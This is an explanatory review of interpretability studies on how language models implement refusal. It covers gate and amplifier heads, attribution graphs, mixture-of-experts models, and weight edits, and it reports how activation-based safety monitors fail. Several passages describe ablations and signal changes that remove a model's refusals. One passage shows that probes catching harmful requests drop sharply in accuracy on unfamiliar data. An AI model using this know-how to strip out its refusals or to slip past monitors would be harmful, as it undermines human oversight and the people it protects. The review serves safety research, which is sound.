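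As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Keeping only the smallest circuits still left more than one.

These networks are tiny and have no attention heads, so the counts don't apply to a chat model. Méloux and colleagues accept this but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should explain why.

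*All Circuits Lead to Rome* used a search that penalised reusing the same edges to find two subgraphs in GPT-2 for the indirect-object task, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each subgraph on its own produced the right name every time, and removing either one reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, close to chance. The two shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either.

Both subgraphs therefore pass the tests of necessity and sufficiency. But they may not be fully independent, because the few edges they share could matter a great deal. Removing just three particular edges from the intact model lowered its accuracy to 31.2%.

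*SafeEvo* repeated its search for refusal neurons several times on one version of Llama-3-8B and got sets of neurons that overlapped by only 0.26 on average. It concludes that the model implements refusal redundantly, and suggests that the neurons common to all the sets may support basic language abilities. If so, those neurons might have the least to do with refusal.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives a reason not to count each subnetwork as a separate mechanism. It extracted 75 circuits from five models for a copying task, using words that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits had different edges, but edges found with one group of words generally worked for the others. Swapping internal values between the groups also left the computation intact. In small models trained to use two different rules, the same approach did detect a real difference.

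The *SafeEvo* sets could likewise be different samples of one refusal mechanism. Their low overlap doesn't show whether they are, because overlap measures only which neurons the sets share, not what the neurons compute.

Méloux and colleagues note that several valid explanations may be acceptable when the aim is to predict or control a model. Yu and colleagues use their masks to choose which parameters to fine-tune, and any set that works is enough for that purpose. A claim to have found the mechanism by which the model normally refuses is harder to support, because a different search might return a different set that scores equally well.

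## How close do current studies come to a circuit for refusal?

A strict circuit for refusal would have to explain how a model gets from recognising a harmful request to writing a refusal. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) probably comes closest, because it assigns roles to individual attention heads and tests whether one of them affects the others.

Recognition alone doesn't produce a refusal. A companion study, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), examined how four models answered questions in Chinese about subjects that are politically sensitive in China. A probe could pick out the sensitive questions from each model's internal state with at least 93.8% accuracy, even for categories of question left out of the probe's training. But the models responded very differently. Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94% of its answers, while GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers 88%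 of the time and refused 12% of the time. Something in each model must connect the recognition to a particular kind of response.

### A gate head and its amplifiers

Frank's most detailed account is of Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 1,152 attention heads. Shortly before the middle of the network, the model forms a signal that the prompt is politically sensitive. A "gate" head reads this signal and writes an output to the residual stream. Later "amplifier" heads respond to that output by strengthening the push towards refusal.

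The evidence comes from 120 pairs of matched prompts, such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and "What happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989?". Frank takes the model's answer to the ordinary prompt and measures how much less likely the model finds that answer after the sensitive one:

gap = log P(answer | ordinary prompt) − log P(answer | sensitive prompt)

A head matters, on this measure, if altering it changes the gap.

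The heads' attention patterns give some support for their roles. On sensitive prompts, the gate attends mostly to the sensitive word, and on the matched ordinary prompts it attends to punctuation. The amplifiers attend mainly to formatting and position tokens, so they probably don't detect the sensitive content directly. These patterns don't establish whether the gate responds to the sensitivity of the whole question or just to certain words.

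### Three rankings of the same heads

Frank ranked the heads in three ways, and the gate's position depended heavily on the method.

The first method measures a head's direct contribution to the output. It compares what the head writes with the difference between two sets of output weights, those for typical refusal words and those for the first word of the ordinary answer:

direct contribution = (head's output) · (weights for refusal words − weights for the answer's first word)

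Frank calculated this for both prompts in each pair and took the difference. The gate ranked 149th among all heads on an initial set of 24 pairs and 292nd on the full 120.

The second method is a partial ablation, which weakens only the part of a head's output along a direction separating sensitive prompts from ordinary ones. (This is called ablation in early versions of the paper and directional intervention in the latest.) The gate ranked sixth by this method, closing 1.8% of the gap, compared with 8.8% for the top head, which is one of the amplifiers.

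The gate ranked first in the third method, an interchange test. Replacing its output on a sensitive prompt with its output on the matched ordinary prompt closed 1.13% of the gap between the two runs. The reverse swap moved the ordinary run 0.34% of the way towards the sensitive one.

These rankings can all be correct because each method measures something different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gate G writes 1 on sensitive prompts and 0 on ordinary ones. Amplifier A writes 4 + 2G, amplifier B writes 3G, and the refusal score is A + B. The score is then 9 on a sensitive prompt and 4 on an ordinary one.

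| Head | Direct contribution (sensitive minus ordinary) | Drop in score when set to zero | Drop in score when given its ordinary value |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 |

B ranks first on direct contribution because it adds the largest difference to the final score. A ranks first when we set heads to zero, but most of that effect comes from the constant 4 that A writes on every prompt. G ranks first in the interchange test because both amplifiers depend on it, although it adds nothing to the score directly. Direct contribution is therefore the measure to use for finding which head writes the refusal, while the interchange test shows where the difference between the prompts enters.

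The real gate seems to resemble G in this respect. It contributes less than 1% of the direct push towards refusal words, but among the heads up to its layer, it makes the second-largest contribution along a direction that separates sensitive prompts from ordinary ones. Later heads could use that information to produce a refusal.

The gate came first in the interchange test, but Frank ran that test on only the ten heads that ranked highest in the partial ablation, so one of the other 1,142 might have done better. The result is very unlikely to be noise, since none of 10,000 random reshufflings of the effects' signs gave any of the ten heads as high a combined score. An earlier abstract of *How Alignment Routes*, published for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, called the gate "causally necessary". The latest version calls it the strongest candidate among the heads tested, which fits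 the evidence better.

### Testing the connection to the amplifiers

To test whether the amplifiers depend on the gate, Frank knocked out the gate and measured how much each later head then contributed directly to refusal. In Qwen, the direct contributions of five of the six amplifiers tested fell by between 0.002 and 0.028, and the 95% confidence interval for each drop excluded zero. The sixth head's contribution rose by 0.018, perhaps because it partly compensates for the loss.

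Similar tests on two smaller models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B, gave mixed but broadly consistent results. Knocking out the proposed gate weakened three of five later heads in Phi and two of three in Gemma.

This is evidence of edges, which most studies of safety heads lack. It is less precise than path patching because the gate could influence an amplifier through other heads or MLP blocks. It also does not show whether the amplifiers depend on information about political sensitivity or on a more general output that the gate provides on many kinds of prompt. Path patching with the gate's value from an ordinary prompt would help separate these possibilities.

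### How much of refusal the gate explains

In the toy model, swapping G's output accounts for the whole difference between the two prompts, but in Qwen, swapping the gate's output accounts for only 1.1% of it. The gate and the six tested amplifiers each supply less than 1% of the direct push towards refusal, so together they supply less than 7%, and most of the signal travels outside the named heads. MLP blocks supply about 23%, and Frank did not break their contribution down into features.

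The gap also measures refusal only indirectly. An answer about the Berlin Wall fits a question about Tiananmen Square poorly whether or not the model has learned to avoid the subject, so part of the gap must come from the mismatch in topic. The gate might therefore explain more than 1.1% of the part that concerns refusal, but a head that only carried information about the topic could also affect the score.

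Qwen does not refuse most of the political prompts. An automated count found refusals on 9 of the 120, including all eight about Tiananmen Square. Human judges used a looser definition of refusal, but two of them still found only 22 and 44. The Qwen results may reflect how the model changes the content of political answers as much as how it refuses.

Frank tested refusal of harmful requests more directly in Phi-4-mini. People judged 33 responses per condition without knowing which version of the model had written each one. The unaltered model refused every time, and altering the gate alone left 32 refusals. Altering ten heads spread across several layers left eight. Altering seven heads in one layer left 30, which suggests that the choice of heads matters more than their number. But the test didn't include a random group of ten heads spread across layers, which would have been a closer comparison.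 In Gemma, altering a group of heads reduced refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29.

As Frank says, the gate does not control refusal by itself. Frank describes it as a local trigger within a more widely distributed process. The study gives no faithfulness score for the gate and amplifiers.

The internal measurements also did not reliably predict which responses would change. In 96 cases from the Phi experiment, Frank compared changes along an internal direction with whether the model refused. The correlation was 0.43 when all the conditions were pooled, but −0.09 after allowing for the average differences between conditions. The measurement could distinguish strong interventions from weak ones, but it could not identify the prompts within a condition on which the model would stop refusing. Refusal varied very little within most conditions, so this is weak evidence that the measurement and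 refusal are unrelated within a condition.

In a further experiment, refusals of the Tiananmen questions fell from eight out of eight to none as Frank weakened the detection signal itself. Adding the signal to ordinary prompts made Qwen refuse up to 75% of those in some categories but none in others. The signal clearly influences refusal, but a single fixed threshold on its strength would be too simple an explanation.

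### Weaker single-head effects in larger models

Frank also screened nine other models and found heads that might act as gates, but these screens did not include the knockout test. The abstract of the earlier version reported the same pattern in all twelve models, while the latest version presents the additional nine only as sources of candidates. The narrower claim is sensible, because a head can affect the gap without triggering anything in later heads.

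These models include four pairs in which a smaller and a larger model come from the same generation. For each pair, the table lists the largest effect of partially ablating any one head and the necessity score of the leading interchange candidate, with the smaller model first.

| Pair | Partial ablation (change in log-probability per token) | Interchange (share of the gap closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 1.015 → 0.129 | 8.4% → 1.9% |
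| Phi-4, 3.8B and 14B | 1.422 → 0.083 | 3.4% → 2.6% |
| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 0.137 → 0.105 | 1.1% → 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 0.906 → 0.016 | 2.4% → 1.3% |

In every model pair, ablation has a smaller effect in the larger model, by a factor of up to 58 for Qwen2.5. Interchange effects are also smaller in three pairs, but the difference is much less. Refusal in larger models may depend on more heads that each contribute less, or self-repair may be stronger.

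The earlier abstract went too far in also concluding that interchange is the only reliable method at scale, because the two columns use different units. The ablation figures are absolute changes, while the interchange figures are shares of the gap. If the gap were smaller in a larger model, the absolute figures could fall even if the share stayed the same. Elsewhere in the panel, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model is an exception to the trend, with an ablation effect of 0.382, about ten times that of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Frank doesn't treat the two as a pair because they come from different releases, but the effect evidently depends on more than size.

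The choice of prompts can also change which head appears to be the gate. When Frank used 120 prompt pairs instead of 16, the leading candidate in the smaller Llama model changed to a head in a much later layer. Before claiming that the same gate exists in several models, researchers need to check that the result holds when the prompts change.

### Attribution graphs of refusal

Anthropic's 2025 work on attribution graphs comes closer to a strict circuit in a different way. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built a "replacement model" by substituting a transcoder for the MLP blocks. A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate the blocks using features that people can label more easily. Researchers can then trace which active features influence which others on a particular prompt and draw the result as a graph.

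Researchers at Anthropic used the method to study refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. In one prompt, they asked how to make a bomb, and they built the graph starting from "I", the usual first word of Claude's refusals. Features for bombs combined with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb, and then features for requests about dangerous weapons. These, together with features for conversations between a person and an assistant, activated a group of features for harmful requests and refusal, which made "I" more likely.

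Every step has a proposed role and an edge leading to the next. The researchers found a similar arrangement when they estimated connections between features without reference to a particular prompt. Features for specific kinds of harm fed into features for harmful requests in general, which led to refusal features. Transcoders trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features. The researchers therefore suggest that a model learns about many separate harms in pre-training and safety training then connects them to refusal.

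The researchers checked some of their graphs by changing features in the original model, including in a related case where Claude declines questions because it doesn't recognise a name. The graphs indicated that "can't answer" features are active by default and that features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. When the researchers activated the known-answer features in a question about the unfamiliar "Michael Batkin", Claude named a seemingly random sport, as expected. But activating features for unknown names in a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan did not make Claude refuse. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so the graph probably captured only part of the mechanism.

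An attribution graph can describe the replacement model correctly and still miss what the original model does. The method divides the MLP computation into features, but it takes the attention patterns as given and doesn't explain why a head attends where it does. That is a serious omission for refusal, because attention has to bring information about the request to the start of the reply. Frank's study identifies heads that may carry this information, but it leaves the MLP blocks undivided.

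Another limitation is that a single graph explains only one token. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which studies how models respond to people who express suicidal thoughts, makes graphs for several words of the actual response and merges them. It ranks each feature by its average importance across those words, so features that matter throughout the response rank above features that matter only once. Averaging could help separate the mechanism of a refusal from the choice of its opening word, but it can also hide a feature that matters a great deal at one decisive point in the response.

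### Harm detectors and refusal writers in mixture-of-experts models

Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design. Each MLP block consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found that routing statistics, such as which experts are used more often for harmful requests, do not reliably identify the experts that carry the refusal signal.

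COAI Research's *How Models Say No* (2026) traced refusal through gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 24 layers. A probe could distinguish harmful from harmless content with 91% accuracy by layer 7, but the model's refusal did not settle until around layer 20. The study also used transcoders to find neurons that were active only on harmful prompts. Removing these neurons' contributions eliminated refusal, but adding the same contributions to harmless prompts had no effect, even at high values.

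In those tests, these neurons were therefore necessary for refusal but not sufficient. The six heads in Llama 2 showed the opposite pattern, since they could start a refusal but weren't needed for one. The neurons may supply one of several inputs that refusal requires, whereas the heads may have passed on a signal that other components had already mostly computed. The additions might also have failed because active harm detectors on a harmless prompt are an unusual combination for later layers. Either way, "harm detector" would be a better name for these neurons than "refusal neuron".

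Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied refusal in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and several Indian languages. In the middle of the network, the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts was similar across the languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between English and the others. But this direction was almost at right angles to the change in the residual stream that accompanied refusal, which was largest in the last layers.

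One study identified a late block of experts that pushes towards refusal and a late attention block that pushes against it. Halving the attention block's output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered. The change affected only one of 35 harmless requests and made ordinary text only slightly less predictable for the model. This is good evidence that the block opposes refusal. However, ablating or editing the individual heads that seemed responsible had no clear effect. Many of the responses in that test ended before the model had reached an answer, so it may have missed some effects. Still, it appears that a whole block can play a role that its highest-ranked heads do not.

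Kompella and Mahajan found a similar arrangement in Qwen3-30B, a second mixture-of-experts model. Attention seemed to play almost no part when they measured only direct contributions to the output. Using a gradient-based method that also estimates indirect effects, they found an attention block that opposed refusal about as strongly as the experts promoted it. Like Frank's gate, this block acts mainly through later components, so its direct contribution showed little of its effect.

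The link from harm detection to refusal in Sarvam may run partly through the text the model generates. Adding the harm direction once raised the probability of refusal words for only a couple of layers, and the effect was gone by the output. Adding it again at each new token made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, compared with 4% of harmless ones. An experiment that traces edges only within the computation of one token would miss this route. Sarvam writes out its reasoning before it answers, so this may not apply to a model that refuses in its first few words.

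### Dependence on the training method

Even an accurate circuit for one model may not describe another with the same architecture. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests in three ways. One method had the model imitate example answers, another added written reasoning about whether a request was safe, and a third, ORPO, trained the model to prefer some answers over others. They then patched layers, heads and MLP blocks between harmful and harmless prompts to see which affected the choice between refusing and complying.

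In Llama, the most influential component after training on examples was an attention head that worked against refusal. Its effect was −0.33, on a scale where 1 means patching a component fully changes the model's preference to that of the other prompt. The same head's effect was only −0.20 after training with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. After training with reasoning, an MLP block that promoted refusal had by far the largest effect, at 0.90. After ORPO, several MLP blocks shared the influence.

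In Qwen, MLP blocks had the most influence whatever the training method. In Gemma, training on examples and ORPO both spread influence fairly evenly over the heads and MLP blocks tested, with effects between 0.24 and 0.47. Training with reasoning left Gemma's heads with effects close to zero and a few MLP blocks with noticeably larger effects than the rest. A list of safety heads from one version of a model could therefore be a poor guide to another, even if both refuse similar requests.

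ORPO needs pairs of better and worse answers, so Nguyen and colleagues used a different set of 11,179 prompts for it, and some of its effects could come from the data rather than the method. The comparison between training on examples and training with reasoning is stronger because those methods used the same prompts. Nguyen and colleagues also used the same random seed for their runs, so the results don't show how much the important components would vary with a different seed.

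Some of the rankings were also unstable. When the team repeatedly resampled the prompts, the rankings in Gemma correlated at 0.93 after training with reasoning, but only 0.45 after training on examples and 0.39 after ORPO. Components with nearly equal effects can easily change places, so their order means little in Gemma, where the effects are evenly spread. The broad shift between heads and MLP blocks is more informative than which component ranks first.

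Nguyen and colleagues measured which components promote or suppress refusal but did not trace edges between them, so what they call "refusal circuits" are circuits only in the loose sense.

### The studies compared

No study in the table meets all five standards. Frank and the attribution graphs come closest to identifying roles and edges, but neither shows how much refusal the proposed parts could produce by themselves. SafeSeek and the edge study of Qwen2.5 tested selected parts in isolation but did not establish what each part computes.

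| Study | Role | Edges | Faithfulness | Specificity | New predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | A gate reads detected content; amplifiers strengthen the push towards refusal | Knocking out the gate weakens most of the later heads tested in three models | No test with the rest ablated; Qwen's gate accounts for 1.1% of the gap | Matched prompts, but little evidence about unrelated tasks | Gates and amplifiers also found in Phi and Gemma; internal changes poorly predict individual refusals |
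| Anthropic's attribution graphs | Labelled features for particular harms, harmful requests and refusal | Traced between features, but attention patterns unexplained | Depends on how well the replacement model matches Claude | Some features respond to one kind of harm, others to many | In the unknown-name case, one prediction succeeded and another failed |
| COAI Research | Neurons detect harmful content | Computation traced across layers, with a long gap between detection and refusal | Neurons necessary but not sufficient | Neurons active only on harmful prompts | Activating the neurons on harmless prompts did not cause refusal |
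| Kompella and Mahajan | Late experts promote refusal; late attention opposes it | Link from detection runs partly through generated text; individual edges untested | No test with the rest ablated | Weakening the attention block affected 1 of 35 harmless requests | Similar opposing blocks found in a second model |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Components promote or suppress refusal; what they compute is unknown | Untested | No test with the rest ablated | Little evidence about the components' other uses | No test of a stated role on new kinds of request |

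## When is an importance score enough, and when is a circuit needed?

An engineer who wants a model to keep refusing harmful requests may not care how it does so. If an importance score identifies which neurons or heads to protect, monitor or strengthen, the engineer can act on it without knowing what they compute. Several studies support this reasonable objection to requiring a circuit.

### Useful results without a mechanism

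Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data is harmless. Yu and colleagues tested whether SafeSeek's masks, learned switches that pick out a small refusal subnetwork, could limit this damage while a model learned to be more helpful. With LoRA, a standard method that trains small added matrices, the share of harmless answers to a set of harmful requests fell from 95.0% to 89.3%. When the masks guided training, the share stayed at about 94%, and the model did about as well as before on a mathematics test.

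The paper describes the training in two incompatible ways, so it isn't clear what the masks did. The training left the refusal subnetwork alone according to the abstract, but changed only that subnetwork according to the methods section. If it changed only the subnetwork, the benefit might come simply from changing very few parameters. Training a random set of parameters of the same size would test this. An engineer could use either version if it works, but the result is weak evidence about what the subnetwork does.

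Chen and colleagues used safety neurons, the ones whose activations changed most in safety training, to predict, before the model wrote an answer, whether it would be harmful. They trained a simple classifier on the activations at the last token of each prompt in one collection, and its accuracy on four other collections averaged 79.4%. When they used a similar detector to block answers, the remaining answers were safer on average, in models both with and without safety training. But they scored only the answers that got through, so the scores don't measure how many harmless answers the detector blocked.

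A detector like this can be useful as long as the neurons' activations correlate reliably enough with harmful answers, even if the neurons don't cause anything.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make refusal depend less on a few heads. During extra safety training, they switched off each head at random half of the time, so the model had to learn to refuse with many combinations of heads. They kept all the heads on while training with ordinary requests, to preserve the model's other abilities.

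In all four models Huang and colleagues tried, harmful answers then increased much more slowly as they ablated more heads. Refusals of harmless requests that look harmful changed by less than 2.5 percentage points, and nearly all scores on general tests changed by less than 2 points. The comparison was with the original models, so some of the benefit could come from the extra safety training and not from switching off heads. Still, the training didn't use a list of safety heads, so they needed an importance score only to check the result.

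### Editing neurons to install refusal

*Faithfulness to Refusal*, a July 2026 audit by Eswar, Seth and colleagues, compared several importance scores by using them to choose which rows of a model's weight matrices to delete. Each row produces one number in a layer's computation. The deletions were meant to make the model refuse harmful requests more often.

In Llama-3.1-8B, edits based on the best scores raised refusal of hateful and criminal requests from below 50% to between 82% and 95%. The edited models refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests. In a control that deleted as many rows from each layer but chose them at random, refusal averaged only 27% for hateful requests and 26% for criminal ones, so the particular rows mattered as well as the layers.

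Two of the successful scoring methods shared only 3% to 6% of their top-ranked rows. Either set is enough for an engineer who wants to edit the model, and Eswar and colleagues don't claim that either one is the mechanism of refusal. For editing, they ask whether the chosen rows are enough to produce the effect and whether random rows fail to produce it. A claim about a circuit would also require evidence that the rows are necessary, and they did not test for that.

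The edits had substantial side effects. On a harder set of harmless requests that look harmful, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell by 22 to 34 percentage points. These side effects might make the edits unsuitable for a real product, but engineers can measure them without a circuit.

A score also has to suit its purpose, and even a very stable ranking can put the wrong rows first. Ranking rows by average activation gave almost the same order from 8 sample texts as from 128 (rank correlation 0.994), but edits based on average activation failed to raise refusal in any of the five categories of request.

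### Finding a behaviour and changing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the intuitive assumption that the place to change something in a model is where the model stores it. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of patching. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", they added random noise to the tokens of the subject, "The Space Needle", until the model lost the answer. They then restored the normal values at a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the answer's probability came back:

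tracing effect = [p(restored) − p(noised)] / [p(normal) − p(noised)]

Here p is the probability of the right answer, "Seattle". It was 0.923 normally and 0.001 with the noise. If restoring some layers brought it to 0.462 (an invented figure), the tracing effect would be 0.5.

Next, they edited the model at different layers to make it give a false answer. Edits were not more successful at layers with larger tracing effects. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

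One reason may be that the editing method's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing was hardly more useful with other editing methods, or when the aim was to erase or strengthen a fact. At most, it explained another 3.2% of the variation in editing success.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing where information normally travels in a model does not show where an edit will have the desired effect. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one place may override what other layers write. By the same reasoning, a head whose removal breaks refusal may not be the best head to train if the goal is to strengthen refusal.

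Later results vary from model to model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that tracing results correlated with the success of edits across layers at 0.98 in one model but only 0.33 in another. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that tracing helped choose where to edit. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing pointed to layer 12, 16 or 20 for the Eiffel Tower's location, depending on how the prompt phrased the fact.

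The simplest way for an engineer to choose a layer is to try some edits and see where they work. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026), editing one fixed layer usually worked nearly as well as editing the best layer for each fact. On the dataset where fixed layers did worst, edits to them succeeded 83% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 85% in Gemma 3, compared with 69% and 68% for layers chosen by tracing. The best layers differed between models, but an engineer could find them by testing edits on a separate set of facts.

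### What a successful edit says about location

Even a very successful edit is weak evidence that the behaviour normally depends on the edited part. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied 16 heads, out of 1,024, that seemed to represent truthfulness. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads had much less effect.

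They then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five of the edits worked about as well as training the whole model.

In the audit of refusal edits, deleting random rows did not install refusal. But deletion is a crude edit, and this result suggests that a better edit to some of those rows might have succeeded.

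### When knowing the role improves the edit

Knowing a component's function does sometimes help an engineer. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) changed which sports three models associated with certain athletes. Training only the parts with the largest effects on the output often worked no better than training the whole model. They then tried training only the MLP layers that look up an athlete's sport and add it to the residual stream, from which later components extract it to produce the answer.

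The lookup edits held up better. When asked about the athletes in a multiple-choice format, models with these edits gave the new answer far more often than models with other edits. The team also retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited at the lookup layers recovered about 20% of the old answers, compared with up to 63% for models whose edits were guided by causal tracing.

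The advantage was not universal, as most methods did about equally well when Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every athlete who played, say, basketball. Getting the benefit also didn't require a full circuit, only knowledge of which layers performed one stage of the process. The equivalent for refusal might be to train the parts that recognise harm rather than the parts that choose the words of a refusal, but success with facts about athletes doesn't show that this would work.

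### Matching the evidence to the claim

An importance score is enough when engineers can directly test the result they want, but not when they want to draw conclusions about cases they haven't tested or about the rest of the model.

| Purpose | What has to be true | Suitable evidence | Is a circuit needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep refusals during further training | Protecting the chosen parts works better than the alternatives | Comparison with standard training and with random parts | No |
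| Flag answers that are likely to be harmful | Activations predict harm on the kinds of request the model receives | Accuracy and false alarms on new examples of those requests | No |
| Make a model refuse more | The edit raises refusal at an acceptable cost | Tests on harmful requests, harmless requests and other tasks | No |
| Rely on a monitor for unfamiliar requests | The parts respond to harm and not to something that often accompanies it | Tests of what the parts read, plus tests on new kinds of request | Tested roles, at least |
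| Explain why a refusal failed | A particular step went wrong | Roles and edges tested on the failed request | The relevant part of one |
| Claim that refusal has no other route | The account includes everything the model uses to refuse | Tests of completeness | Yes, a complete one |
| Claim that another model refuses in the same way | The same roles and edges exist there | New tests in that model | Yes |

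Monitors are known to do worse on unfamiliar requests. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examined classifiers that detect harmful requests from a model's internal activations. They were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. The paper concludes that the classifiers had learned superficial patterns. An importance score for a safety neuron would not reveal such a pattern. If engineers knew that the neuron responded mainly to alarming words, they could predict that it would miss a harmful request in neutral language.

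The claim that there is no other route needs the most evidence. A monitor that catches many harmful answers can be useful even if it misses some. But to promise that watching a few heads is enough, engineers would need to know that harmful answers can't arise without a visible change in those heads. Wang and Veitch similarly argue that monitoring truthfulness through a small set of heads would require those heads to be unique, or at least necessary. The sets of rows in the refusal audit barely overlap, which is a reason to expect other routes.

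Explaining a failure requires more than an importance score but less than a full circuit. Suppose a model helps with a fraud when it should have refused. An importance score might identify a head that usually matters for refusal, but it wouldn't show whether the model failed to recognise the fraud or recognised it without passing the information on. More varied examples of fraud might fix the first problem, while the second might need training that strengthens the link between recognising harm and refusing. To tell these apart, engineers need to know what a few components do and how they connect.

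Engineers can rerun a score on a new model, which often takes less work than tracing a circuit. But the best scoring method can differ between models. In the refusal audit, integrated gradients gave the better edits in nine of ten comparisons on two small Llama models, but the two main methods did equally well overall on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. A circuit found in one model would at least give researchers specific roles and connections to test for in another.
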